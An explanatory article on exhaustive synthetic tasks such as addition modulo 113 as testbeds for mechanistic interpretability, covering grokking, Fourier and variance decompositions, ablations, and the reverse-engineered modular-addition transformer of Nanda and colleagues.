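# Exhaustive synthetic tasks as testbeds for studying neural network internals

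## What an exhaustive task is and why researchers use one

An exhaustive synthetic task is a problem that researchers invent for a neural network and keep small enough for a computer to run every possible input. The best-known example is modular addition, in which sums wrap around at a fixed number, as hours do on a clock. If the fixed number is 113, then 5 + 7 is still 12, but 60 + 70 is 17, because 130 exceeds 113 by 17, and 112 + 1 is 0. Each operand (a number being added) can be any whole number from 0 to 112, so there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs. They fit in a square grid called the input table, which has one cell for each pair.

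Researchers train small networks on tables like this one to find out how networks arrive at their answers. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a network. In large language models, such work is slow and its results are hard to check, since nobody can test a model on every sentence a user might type. With only 12,769 inputs, a researcher can measure any quantity inside the network for every input and check a proposed explanation against the whole table.

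### From two numbers to 113 scores

A neural network is a sequence of arithmetic steps that use adjustable numbers called weights. Training starts from random weights and updates them thousands of times. Each update measures how wrong the outputs are on the training examples (the loss) and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Runs that start from different random weights (different seeds) end in different networks, even on identical data.

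A network's activations are the numbers it computes on the way from an input to an output. They change with the input, while the weights are fixed once training ends. The network computes in layers, each feeding the next. A neuron is one position in a layer. It multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results, and passes the total through a simple function, often one that replaces negative totals with zero.

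A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as whether the first operand is even. The network may represent it with a single neuron or with a direction, which is a particular combination of many neurons' activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, adds the condition that turning the feature up or down should change the network's behaviour to match.

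For addition modulo 113, the network outputs one number, called a logit, for each of the 113 possible answers. The answer with the highest logit is the network's answer.

Most later work on this task refers back to a one-layer transformer, a much smaller version of the networks behind chatbots, which Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained and analysed in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Its input is three symbols: a, b and an equals sign. Each number is a single symbol with no digits, so nothing in the input shows that 6 is next to 5. The first step, the embedding, looks up a list of 128 learned numbers for each symbol and adds a second list that marks its position. Each of four attention heads then works out how much weight to give each position and adds a mixture of what it finds there to the running total at the equals sign, called the residual stream.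 That total feeds a layer of 512 neurons, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), and two further grids of weights turn the 512 activations into 113 logits. These dimensions imply roughly 225,000 weights, compared with 12,769 cells in the table, so the network has ample room to store the answers one by one without learning a rule.

### Training on part of the table

To see whether a network has found the rule, researchers train it on some of the cells and test it on the others. With 5 in place of 113 the table is small enough to print. The filled cells here are the training set, and the question marks are the test set:

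| a \ b | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | ? | ? | ? | 3 | ? |
| **1** | ? | 2 | ? | ? | 0 |
| **2** | 2 | ? | ? | 0 | ? |
| **3** | ? | 4 | ? | ? | ? |
| **4** | ? | ? | 1 | ? | 3 |

Nanda and colleagues trained a network to add modulo 113 on 30 percent of the pairs, about 3,830, and tested it on all of the remaining 8,940 or so. Together these are all the possible inputs, so the test accuracy is an exact measure of how the network does on pairs it hasn't seen. By contrast, if a network that labels photographs gets 95 percent of 10,000 test pictures right, that figure is an estimate from a sample. It has a margin of error of about 0.4 points from chance alone, and the network may do much worse on other kinds of pictures.

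The count describes only one trained network, however. A claim about how networks trained on this table generally behave still rests on a sample of runs, which was five seeds in the main experiment of Nanda and colleagues. Some unseen cells are also less new than others. Since a + b equals b + a, a random split leaves many test cells whose mirror image is in the training set, and a network that ignores the order of its operands can answer those correctly just by memorizing the training cells.

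Tables of this kind first drew wide attention because networks trained on them can show an odd effect called grokking, a jump to correct answers on unseen inputs long after the network has fitted its training inputs. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022), a paper from OpenAI, first reported and named the effect.

Their most striking run used division modulo 97, where x/y is the number that gives x when multiplied by y, again wrapping round at 97. They trained the network on half of the table. It got nearly all of those cells right in under 1,000 steps, but it did no better than chance on the other half until about 100,000 steps and came close to a perfect score there only near a million steps. In Nanda and colleagues' experiment, performance on the unseen cells jumped after about 10,000 passes through the training data.

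Grokking depends on the conditions of training. When Power and colleagues trained on a larger share of the table, training and test accuracy rose nearly together. The role of weight decay, which steadily pulls all weights towards zero during training, is less settled. Nanda and colleagues got no grokking on modular arithmetic without weight decay or some other restraint on the weights, but the million-step run on division showed grokking without weight decay. The two groups' training also differed in other ways, and noise from small random batches of training data may have had a similar effect to weight decay in the earlier work.

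Grokking also occurs outside small tables. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced it on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on algorithmic data. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found it in linear regression and Gaussian processes, which are statistical methods without neurons. A small table makes grokking easy to produce and study, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for grokking.

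### Reasons for the choice

Addition modulo 113 doesn't require a neural network, but researchers train networks on such tasks partly because simple arithmetic gives the correct output for every pair of inputs. At least one good procedure is usually already known, so researchers have something definite to look for inside the network. They may find a different procedure, as in the network studied by Nanda and colleagues, which adds using sines and cosines. By contrast, no one can write down the rule that picks the right next word for a language model.

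Running a model on the full table takes seconds at most on current hardware, and training also takes little compute. Power and colleagues recommended these tasks partly because the experiments can be reproduced quickly on a single graphics processor. In one experiment, on rearrangements of five objects, they trained with seven seeds while varying the share of the table available for training. When that share was around 25 to 30 percent, removing a further one percent of the data increased the median time to generalise by 40 to 50 percent. Measuring this relation takes many complete training runs, which would be impractical with a large model.

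A full run also checks every input, so it catches errors that a sample could miss. *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1985) describes networks trained to add two binary numbers between 0 and 3, which makes sixteen possible sums. With only two neurons between input and output, about half of the attempts got stuck. A stuck network got fifteen sums right but gave 4 for 3 + 3. A test of four of the sixteen sums, chosen at random, would miss this error three times out of four.

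Whether lessons from such tables carry over to networks that meet realistic inputs is a separate matter, and a disputed one.

### What belongs to the class

In a synthetic task, a rule generates the examples, and many synthetic tasks have too many possible inputs to list. Suppose a network has to add two real numbers between 0 and 1. There are infinitely many such pairs. Even if each number is stored in the usual 32-bit format, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ pairs of bit patterns, and a machine that checked a billion a second would need almost 600 years to check them all. The researcher therefore has to test a sample and trust that the network does nothing unexpected on the untested inputs.

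Whether a task can be run exhaustively depends on the hardware, the size of the network and the input format. Addition of two five-digit numbers has ten billion input pairs, which is feasible to run through a tiny network but not a big one. "Every possible input" is well defined for addition modulo 113 because the network accepts exactly 113 number symbols.

Besides modular arithmetic, exhaustive tasks include Boolean functions that take a string of bits and return one bit. Parity, for example, returns whether the number of ones is odd. A string of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so ten bits give 1,024 inputs and twenty give about a million. Another common task is finding the maximum of a short list. If each list has three whole numbers from 0 to 63, there are 262,144 possible lists.

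A third exhaustive task is multiplying the elements of a group. A group is a collection of moves in which doing any two in a row has the same effect as a single move from the collection, and every move can be undone. The 120 ways of rearranging five objects form a group, and its multiplication table has 14,400 cells. The table for modular addition is also a group table, where the moves are turns of a clock hand.

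Tasks with different mathematical definitions can be the same task for a network. For example, starting from 1 and repeatedly multiplying by 2 modulo 5 gives 1, 2, 4, 3. If these results are labeled 0, 1, 2, 3 in that order, multiplying any two of them modulo 5 is equivalent to adding their labels modulo 4. Multiplying 2 by 4 gives 3, and adding their labels, 1 and 2, gives 3, which is the label of 3. A similar relabeling works for any prime p. Power and colleagues pointed out that multiplication modulo p (leaving out zero) is therefore indistinguishable from addition modulo p − 1 for a network that receives only symbols.

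A network may fail to find a rule even when its formula is short. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, their networks fitted the training cells but did not generalise within the allotted training time, even when trained on 95 percent of the table.

### Early networks and the return of small tables

The sixteen-sum adder comes from the report in which Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams set out back-propagation, a method still used to work out how each weight should change by passing errors backwards through the layers. Nearly all of the report's test problems had few enough possible inputs to list in full. For the adder, they printed the state of every hidden neuron (a neuron between input and output) on all sixteen inputs. They also trained networks hundreds of times on exclusive-or, which has four possible inputs and outputs 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1, and only two runs failed.

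*Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986), a short letter to *Nature* published a year later, is the better-known version and contains two exhaustive tasks. In the first, a network with six input bits and two hidden neurons has to detect whether the string reads the same in both directions. Training took 1,425 sweeps through all 2⁶ = 64 strings, eight of which are symmetrical. No strings were left for a test, and the interest lay entirely in how the network solved the task.

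That solution is simple enough to follow by hand. In each hidden neuron, the weights on mirror-image positions are equal in size and opposite in sign, so a symmetrical string cancels to zero. Both hidden neurons then stay off, and the output comes on. The three weights on either side of the middle have sizes of about 3.6, 7.2 and 14.2, close to a ratio of 1:2:4, so each of the eight patterns that can fill one half of the string produces a different total, which only its own mirror image can cancel. The second hidden neuron has the same weights with the signs reversed, so any other string switches on one of the two, which shuts off the output. This argument covers all 64 strings.

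The second task used two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian. The network received a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "aunt", and had to name the relative. With 24 people and 12 relationships there are 288 such questions, but most have no answer in the trees. According to the letter, there are 104 facts, which matches the trees if a question with two right answers, like the one about Colin's aunts, counts once. The network trained on 100 of these facts and got the other four right, which is a small test even though it covers every remaining fact.

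The hidden neurons are better evidence that the network had learned the structure of the families. One separated English from Italian people, another encoded a person's generation, and a third encoded the person's branch of the family. None of these properties was explicit in the input, which had one neuron for each person and one for each relationship. To make the weights easier to interpret, Rumelhart and colleagues shrank every weight by 0.2 percent after each update, an early use of weight decay.

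In the decades that followed, researchers used algorithmic problems mostly to test what networks could do. Power and colleagues list copying, reversing and sorting sequences, and arithmetic on long numbers, for which researchers typically used an unlimited supply of examples and often tested how well a network handled longer inputs. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers who wanted to look inside networks during this period studied ones that processed photographs and text.

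Researchers returned to small, complete tables in 2022 with grokking, a puzzle about learning that they could reproduce in an afternoon. Nanda and colleagues published their dissection a year later. In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) already called modular addition "a standard testbed for toy interpretability research". Their table had 59 × 59 = 3,481 cells, fewer than the one for 113, and they used it to compare hundreds of circuits. A circuit is the set of components and connections that carries out a given computation.

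## What can be measured exactly when every input is run

For a network that adds two numbers modulo 113, a researcher can run all 12,769 input pairs and record one neuron's activation for each pair in a 113 × 113 table. Nanda and colleagues plotted these tables as heat maps for several neurons in their network, and each map showed a pattern that repeated in both directions.

The simplest statistics to compute from a table of a neuron's values on every possible input are the mean and the variance (the average squared distance from the mean). We can also compute the neuron's highest value, the share of inputs that switch it on, and its correlation with any other neuron. All of these are exact, apart from the computer's rounding, because no input is left out.

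The fraction of variance explained, the usual measure of how well a formula describes a neuron, is also exact. It equals 1 minus the formula's mean squared error over all cells of the table divided by the neuron's variance. A formula that is right everywhere scores 1, and one that does only as well as always predicting the neuron's mean scores 0.

### Splitting a table by operand

A network that adds has to combine its two operands somewhere. To find out whether this has already happened at a given neuron, a researcher can split the neuron's table into parts:

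f(a, b) = m + r(a) + c(b) + j(a, b)

Here m is the mean of the whole table. The effect of the first operand, r(a), is the average of row a minus m, and the effect of the second, c(b), is the average of column b minus m. The combined effect, j(a, b), is what remains in a cell after subtracting m, r(a) and c(b), and it depends on both operands together.

*Neural Decomposition* (2020) points out that without a rule such as subtracting the averages, the combined term can include variation that a single operand could explain. Subtracting the averages also makes the variances of the three effects add up to the variance of the neuron, so each effect has a definite share of that variance.

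With p = 5 the split is easy to do by hand. Imagine a "joint" neuron whose activity is cos(2π(a + b)/5), allowing negative values to keep the arithmetic simple:

| a \ b | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0 |
| **1** | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0 |
| **2** | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0 |
| **3** | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 0 |
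| **4** | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0 |

Every row holds the same five numbers in a different order, and so does every column. The five numbers sum to zero. Knowing only a or only b therefore gives no information about the neuron's value, and all of its variance (0.5) comes from the combined effect of a and b.

Now imagine a "separate" neuron whose activity is cos(2πa/5) + cos(2πb/5):

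| a \ b | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 2.00 | 1.31 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.31 | 1.00 |
| **1** | 1.31 | 0.62 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| **2** | 0.19 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −1.62 | −0.50 | −0.81 |
| **3** | 0.19 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −1.62 | −0.50 | −0.81 |
| **4** | 1.31 | 0.62 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0.62 | 0.31 |

The mean is again zero, and the column averages are the same as the row averages. For a = 1 and b = 2, the row contributes 0.31 and the column −0.81, which add up to the cell's value of −0.50. The contributions add up to the cell's value in all 25 cells, so the combined effect is zero. Each operand accounts for half of the variance.

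Sampling only a few cells can give the opposite result. Suppose a researcher has only the four cells in the top left corner of the joint neuron's table: 1.00, 0.31, 0.31 and −0.81. The row averages are about 0.65 and −0.25, and the column averages are the same. By the same split, the single operands account for 97 percent of the variance in these four cells, although they account for none of it in the full table.

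Larger samples reduce the problem but don't remove it. With 500 random pairs modulo 113, each row or column contains four or five sampled cells on average. For a purely joint neuron, chance differences between the averages of so few cells would make each operand appear to explain roughly 22 percent of the variance. Correcting for this bias still leaves a margin of error.

Statisticians call the split the functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) decomposition. *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (2026) applies it to activations in language models and traces it to a 1948 paper by Hoeffding. In a network with many continuous inputs, the averages become integrals over many dimensions, and *Neural-ANOVA* (2024) calls computing them a primary challenge of the method. In the table for addition modulo 113, each row average is the mean of 113 numbers.

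The split depends on a convention, and *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) shows that other rules for dividing up a function give different combined effects. For example, a researcher could measure the effect of a while holding b at zero instead of averaging over b. The joint neuron equals cos(2πa/5) when b = 0, so it would have a large single-operand effect under this rule. The separate neuron has no combined effect under either rule.

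### What a sample misses

Suppose a feature is active on only 3 of the 12,769 pairs. A random sample of 500 pairs has about an 89 percent chance of missing all three. If the sample includes just one of them, the feature will seem to be active on 1 input in 500, more than eight times its true rate. To have a 95 percent chance of including at least one, a researcher would need to sample about 8,100 pairs, nearly two thirds of the table.

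Suppose a neuron's activation follows a wave of height 1 except in three cells, where it is higher by 1. A full run is certain to include those cells, but a researcher who looks only at summary figures can still overlook them, because a formula that leaves them out still explains more than 99.9 percent of the variance. To find them, the researcher has to list the cells with the largest errors, which is easy when every cell is available.

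### Sines and cosines on a table

A discrete Fourier transform rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. Take a list f(0), f(1), …, f(p − 1) with p odd. For each frequency k from 1 to (p − 1)/2, compute two coefficients:

A_k = (2/p) × the sum over x of f(x) cos(2πkx/p)

B_k = (2/p) × the sum over x of f(x) sin(2πkx/p)

Each coefficient measures how closely the list rises and falls with one wave. Multiplying each wave by its coefficient and adding the results to the list's mean gives back the list exactly. For p = 113, the mean, 56 cosine coefficients and 56 sine coefficients make 113 numbers, the same as the length of the list. Higher frequencies add nothing, because they repeat the lower ones at whole numbers. For example, a cosine of frequency 60 has the same values there as one of frequency 53.

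The variance at frequency k is (A_k² + B_k²)/2, and summing this over all frequencies gives the variance of the list. A plot of the variance at each frequency is called a spectrum. A spectrum is sparse if a few frequencies account for almost all of the variance, and dense if the variance is spread over most frequencies.

For a table, the transform uses products. Each product multiplies one function of a by one function of b, where each function is the constant, a cosine or a sine. With 113 choices for each operand there are 12,769 products, one for every cell of the table. They sort neatly into the parts of the split:

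| Function of a | Function of b | Number of products | Part of the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| constant | constant | 1 | mean |
| wave | constant | 112 | first operand alone |
| constant | wave | 112 | second operand alone |
| wave | wave | 12,544 | combined effect |

The separate neuron from the example with p = 5 needs one product from each of the two single-operand groups. The joint neuron needs two combined products, since

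cos(2π(a + b)/5) = cos(2πa/5) cos(2πb/5) − sin(2πa/5) sin(2πb/5).

This identity is one reason waves suit modular addition. If the numbers from 0 to p − 1 are spaced evenly around a circle, like the hours on a clock, adding b to a turns a hand pointing at a by b steps. A full turn brings the hand back to where it started, just as adding p changes nothing in addition modulo p. The cosine and sine of the hand's angle are the coordinates of its tip. The identity and a similar one for the sine give the tip's position for a + b from its positions for a and b, using only products and sums.

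The circle also explains why the transform of an addition table can be simple. Any quantity that depends only on the wrapped sum is a mixture of waves in a + b. The identities expand each of these waves into products of a wave in a and a wave in b that have the same frequency. Modulo 113, only 224 of the 12,544 possible products have matching frequencies.

A neuron can't multiply two waves directly, because it only adds up its inputs and applies a simple function to the total. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, showed how the products arise in a two-layer network whose neurons square their totals. The total is one number looked up for a plus one number looked up for b, so it has no combined effect at all. If it is cos x + cos y, where x = 2πka/p and y = 2πkb/p, then squaring gives

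1 + ½ cos 2x + ½ cos 2y + cos(x + y) + cos(x − y).

The last two terms depend on both operands and hold 80 percent of the variance, so the share of the combined effect jumps from 0 to 80 percent in one step. However, half of this combined variance follows the difference a − b, which doesn't help with addition, so a large combined effect doesn't prove that a neuron computes the sum. In the weights that Gromov worked out by hand, the unwanted waves nearly cancel when the next layer adds up many neurons.

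Networks that add don't always use pure sine waves. According to *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026), networks without attention whose neurons replace negative totals with zero learn input weights close to a square wave, which alternates between two values. A single sine wave can match only about 81 percent of a square wave's variance. The rest appears in the spectrum as extra frequencies, even though the square wave is no more complicated a pattern than the sine wave.

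*A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) compared the embeddings that different networks learned for addition modulo 97. The five strongest frequencies held 98.5 percent of the squared strength in a transformer but only about 75 percent in networks without attention. The difference may be smaller than it looks, because these figures come from one seed per type of network and one of the transformer's five frequencies is the constant term.

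### Exact ablation

An ablation removes or replaces part of a network's activity to see what depends on it. A researcher who runs the ablated network on every input gets another full table, which shows the ablation's effect on each pair. The researcher can then count exactly how many answers change and check whether the pairs with changed answers have anything in common.

The researcher still has to decide what to put in place of the missing part. Nanda and colleagues tried two options on the connection that carries the residual stream past the MLP. Setting it to zero raised the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 9.1 × 10⁻⁷, and setting it to its average raised the loss to 7.3 × 10⁻⁷. Accuracy stayed the same in both cases, so they treated the connection as unimportant. Setting the attention heads to zero raised the loss to 24.3, much worse than the loss of about 4.7 for a network that gives all 113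 answers equal odds.

Researchers can also swap in the activity from a different input. The effect depends on which input they pick, but the network is small enough to try all 12,769² combinations, or about 163 million. The average over all of them is exact, although researchers must still judge whether swapping, averaging or zeroing is the fairest test.

Researchers can also ablate frequencies in a network's outputs. Nanda and colleagues applied the two-dimensional Fourier transform to the network's logits for all 12,769 input pairs, set chosen frequencies to zero, transformed back and computed the loss from the altered logits. This requires the complete table because each Fourier coefficient is an average over all the cells.

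### The right order for the numbers

The Fourier transform treats its input as an ordered list. The natural order for addition is 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, but the network's input doesn't show this order, and another operation may need a different one. Running every input doesn't determine which order is right.

Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) trained one-layer transformers on various operations modulo 97 in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*. The spectrum of the embedding was sparse for addition, but for multiplication they reported that the network used all frequencies equally. They did not try to explain fully how the multiplication network worked.

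The picture changes if the numbers are ordered by their discrete logarithms, the labels that turn multiplication into addition, as in the earlier example modulo 5. Modulo 7, starting from 1 and repeatedly multiplying by 3 gives 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, and the logarithm of a number is its place in this sequence, counting from 0.

A network can therefore multiply by using the circle method on the logarithms. It would need waves that are smooth in the order of the logarithms, such as this one:

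| Number | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Logarithm** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| **Wave** | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

In the usual order from 1 to 6, the same values are 1.0, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −1.0, which doesn't look like a wave. If a researcher takes this list and the matching sine, enters 0 for the number zero, and applies the ordinary transform modulo 7, the two lists together have exactly the same strength at all three frequencies. A standard result about Gauss sums in number theory shows that this holds for any such pair of waves and any odd prime. So a network that uses one frequency in the order of the logarithms will have a flat spectrum in the usual order.

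Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, tested this on a one-layer transformer that multiplies modulo 113, using all 12,544 pairs without zero. He measured how unequal the frequencies were with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all are equally strong and close to 1 if one has nearly everything. He also counted the neurons with more than 85 percent of their squared strength at a single frequency. Between the two columns below, only the order of the numbers differs:

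| | Usual order | Order of logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of the embedding | 0.07 | 0.58 |
| Frequencies more than five times as strong as the median | 0 | 4 |
| Single-frequency neurons, out of 512 | 0 | 496 |

The order in Nguyen's result comes from the task, not from a search through the data, and it simplifies 496 neurons at once. This makes the result more convincing than finding an order that makes one list look smooth, which is possible for almost any list, for example by sorting it. The only free choice is the number to multiply by, which was 3 here too. Modulo 113 there are 48 possible choices, and switching between them renames the frequencies but doesn't change how many are strong.

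Nguyen also reports sparse spectra for ten primes from 59 to 113. Across different seeds at 113, he found the mechanism in about 80 percent of runs. He still calls it universal and does not describe what the other runs learned. He did no ablations, so the evidence that the network relies on these four frequencies is indirect.

Part of the idea had appeared earlier in *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024), where Doshi, He and colleagues reordered the weights of a two-layer network by discrete logarithm and found periodic patterns modulo 97. They also used logarithms to write down weights that solve multiplication, which Gromov had been unable to do a year earlier. Nguyen wrongly includes them among earlier researchers who had analysed multiplication only with the ordinary transform.

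### Numbers without an inverse

Logarithms work for a prime modulus because every number except zero has an inverse, so multiplication by it can be undone. This fails for a composite modulus. Modulo 15, for example, both 4 × 3 and 14 × 3 equal 12, so the product 12 and the factor 3 don't determine the other factor. Therefore, no single reordering turns the whole multiplication table into an addition table.

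Chen, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplication Beyond Groups*, trained one-layer transformers on tables of this kind, mainly modulo 165, which is 3 × 5 × 11. They sorted the numbers into classes by the largest factor each number shares with the modulus. Modulo 6, for example, the classes are {1, 5}, {2, 4}, {3} and {0}. Multiplication within {2, 4} has an identity and inverses: 4 × 4 = 4 and 4 × 2 = 2, so 4 acts as 1, and 2 × 2 = 4, so 2 is its own inverse. Each class has its own version of logarithms, sometimes with several coordinates.

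The numbers modulo 165 fall into eight classes, with between 1 and 80 members each. With the numbers in their usual order, the spectrum of the embedding had some visible bands but no clear structure. Chen and colleagues then applied a separate transform within each class. In the class of 80 numbers that have inverses, 8 of the 79 frequencies accounted for 97 percent of the squared strength. The evidence is weaker in small classes, since in a class of 8 numbers it took 4 of the 7 frequencies to reach 99 percent.

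Chen and colleagues also tested a formula for the network's logits. It predicts a high score for a candidate answer if the candidate's inverse within its class cancels the product of a and b. For each class, they compared the formula with the logits on every pair that leads to that class. The formula explained 99 percent of the variance for a class with two members but only 71 percent for the class of 80, which covers 6,400 of the 27,225 pairs. Because they ran every pair, the shortfall is not a sampling error. They suggest that distorted waves or corrections for particular classes may account for it.

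They describe their evidence as "only correlational" because they measured the network without ablating anything. Their method also needs a modulus without repeated prime factors. Modulo 4, for instance, the class of 2 contains only 2, and 2 × 2 = 0 falls outside it, so logarithms can't be defined within the class. How networks handle such tables is still unknown.

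## One network taken apart on addition modulo 113

Nanda and colleagues wanted to explain grokking. They took one network that had grokked, worked out how it adds, and then went back through its training to find out when that method had appeared. Later studies of modular addition often extend or dispute some part of their account.

Nanda and colleagues trained this one-layer transformer with weight decay on 30 percent of the pairs for 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training data. Each update used all the training pairs, so one epoch is one update. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right answer, averaged over pairs. After training, the loss on the unseen pairs was 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, which corresponds to a probability of about 99.99998 percent.

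### Adding angles

The network adds by the circle method, which represents numbers as angles. At frequency k, the number x corresponds to kx/113 full turns. At frequency 14, for example, adding 1 to a number increases its angle by about 44.6 degrees. The sum 60 + 70 is 17 modulo 113. At this frequency, 60 has an angle of 156.1 degrees and 70 an angle of 242.1 degrees, not counting full turns. They add up to 398.2 degrees, which is a full turn plus 38.2 degrees, the angle of 17.

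The network holds each angle as a cosine and a sine. The identities for adding angles give it the cosine and sine of the summed angle. It then compares the summed angle with the angle of every candidate answer c, using one more identity, where w stands for 2πk/113:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

The result is 1 if the two angles agree and less than 1 if they don't. For a given candidate, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers, so the network can store them as weights. This last step needs only multiplication by those weights and addition.

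A single frequency picks out the right answer only barely. At frequency 14, eight steps turn the angle by 356.8 degrees, almost a full turn. The wrong answer 25 therefore scores 0.998 for 60 + 70, when the right answer, 17, scores 1. The network gets around this by adding up the scores at five frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues call its key frequencies. With equal weights, the scores are:

| Frequency | Right answer | 1 step off | 8 steps off | 16 steps off |
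|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.712 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.367 | −0.990 | 0.962 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.651 | 0.819 | 0.341 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.692 | 0.986 | 0.945 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.969 | −0.418 | −0.651 |
| **Sum** | **5** | **−1.97** | **1.40** | **2.59** |

All five cosines reach 1 together only at the right answer. Frequency 14 gives the answer eight steps off almost the same score as the right one, but frequency 35 scores it much lower. Both frequencies give the answer 16 steps off a high score, but the other three bring its total down. No wrong answer has a higher total than that one, and the right answer beats it by about 2.4, compared with a lead of 0.002 using frequency 14 alone. The trained network weights its frequencies unequally, with frequency 42 counting about 1.6 times as much as frequency 35.

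### How the transformer carries out the steps

The embedding supplies the cosines and sines. Its spectrum has six strong frequencies, and the later parts of the network make significant use of five of them.

The identities for the summed angle also need products, such as cos(wa) × cos(wb). An attention head can provide them because it multiplies what it copies from a position by the weight it gives that position, and both can depend on the operands. In this network, at most 0.4 percent of the attention from the equals sign goes to itself on average, so each head in effect splits its attention between a and b. The head looks up a score for each operand, and the difference between the two scores determines the split. Each head's scores follow a wave of one frequency. A formula built from these waves explains 98 to 99 percent of the variance in each head's attention.

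Two heads, working at frequencies 35 and 52, mostly copy waves of their own frequency, so their outputs contain products at that frequency. The other two both work at frequency 42, but when one favours a, the other favours b by about the same amount. Since they copy nearly identical content, their combined output is just the original waves of both operands at all five frequencies. Nanda and colleagues suspect that weight decay keeps the embedding small and that the network uses these two heads to compensate.

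The products at the remaining frequencies have to come from the MLP. For 433 of its 512 neurons, a formula made of waves of one frequency and their products explains more than 85 percent of the variance. These neurons can be grouped by frequency, and the group for frequency 14 has 44 neurons. The weights from those 44 neurons to the 113 answers consist almost entirely of a cosine and a sine at frequency 14. The five frequencies therefore stay largely separate until the network adds up the scores.

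### Evidence for the algorithm

Nanda and colleagues give four lines of evidence. The first is the waves throughout the network, and another is the single-frequency neurons. Waves alone would be weak evidence, because a network could contain them without using them to add.

A more direct line of evidence comes from the weights between the neurons and the logits. If the account is right, these weights should read the cosine and sine of the summed angle from the neurons, at each of the five frequencies. That makes ten combinations of neurons. Nanda and colleagues computed each combination's value on every pair. For the cosine at frequency 14, they got

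44.6 cos(wa) cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa) sin(wb),

leaving out smaller terms. This is close to 44.1 cos(w(a + b)), since the two coefficients are nearly equal. That single term explains 93.2 percent of the variance. Across the ten combinations, the figure ranges from 93.2 to 98.2 percent. They then fitted the logits themselves with a sum of the five terms cos(w(a + b − c)), each with one adjustable coefficient. The table of logits has 113 × 113 × 113 entries, about 1.44 million, and five coefficients explain 95 percent of their variance.

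The last line of evidence is ablation. Nanda and colleagues replaced parts of the network with the matching parts of the algorithm, or removed them, and measured the loss again:

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Formulas in place of the 433 single-frequency neurons | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Only waves in a + b at the key frequencies kept in the neurons | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Only the key frequencies kept in the logits | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
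| Five-term formula in place of the logits | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| The ten combinations removed from the neurons' activity | 5.27 |

Removing any one key frequency from the logits raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Without the ten combinations, the network's loss was higher than the roughly 4.7 expected from chance.

Several of the replacements lower the loss, which suggests that what they leave out is mostly noise. The gain is smaller than it looks, because going from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ is roughly equivalent to raising the right answer's already wide lead in the logits from about 15 to 17.

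### The missing 5 percent

The formula leaves 5 percent of the variance in the logits unexplained, although Nanda and colleagues write that they "fully reverse engineer the algorithm" and *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (2026) still calls this solution "fully understood".

The formula gives the right answers without that 5 percent. A single wrong answer on the roughly 8,940 test pairs would push its average loss above 7 × 10⁻⁵, more than a thousand times the measured loss. The formula also depends only on a + b − c, so the right answer leads by the same margin on every pair in the table, including the training pairs.

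For the same reason, the formula can't explain why the network is more confident on some pairs than on others. Those differences all come from the 5 percent that the formula leaves out. If a similar network made a few mistakes, they would also come from this remainder, because the formula makes none. A researcher can mostly ignore the remainder when working out what this network computes, but it would be the important part for predicting rare failures.

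The share of variance explained is also a poor guide to accuracy. Nanda and colleagues trained one of their other networks on 80 percent of the table. It had only two key frequencies, and the formula explained 64 percent of the variance in its logits, but the network got more than 99.95 percent of the test pairs right. They count it as a variation on the same algorithm, despite the unexplained variance.

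A second gap is that Nanda and colleagues described the MLP's inputs and outputs but not how it turns one into the other, as Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Modular addition without black-boxes*. It isn't obvious why hundreds of such simple neurons should produce clean waves in a + b. Yip and colleagues explained this for a related transformer with fixed attention, where the neurons' contributions approximate an integral by adding up like thin rectangles under a curve.

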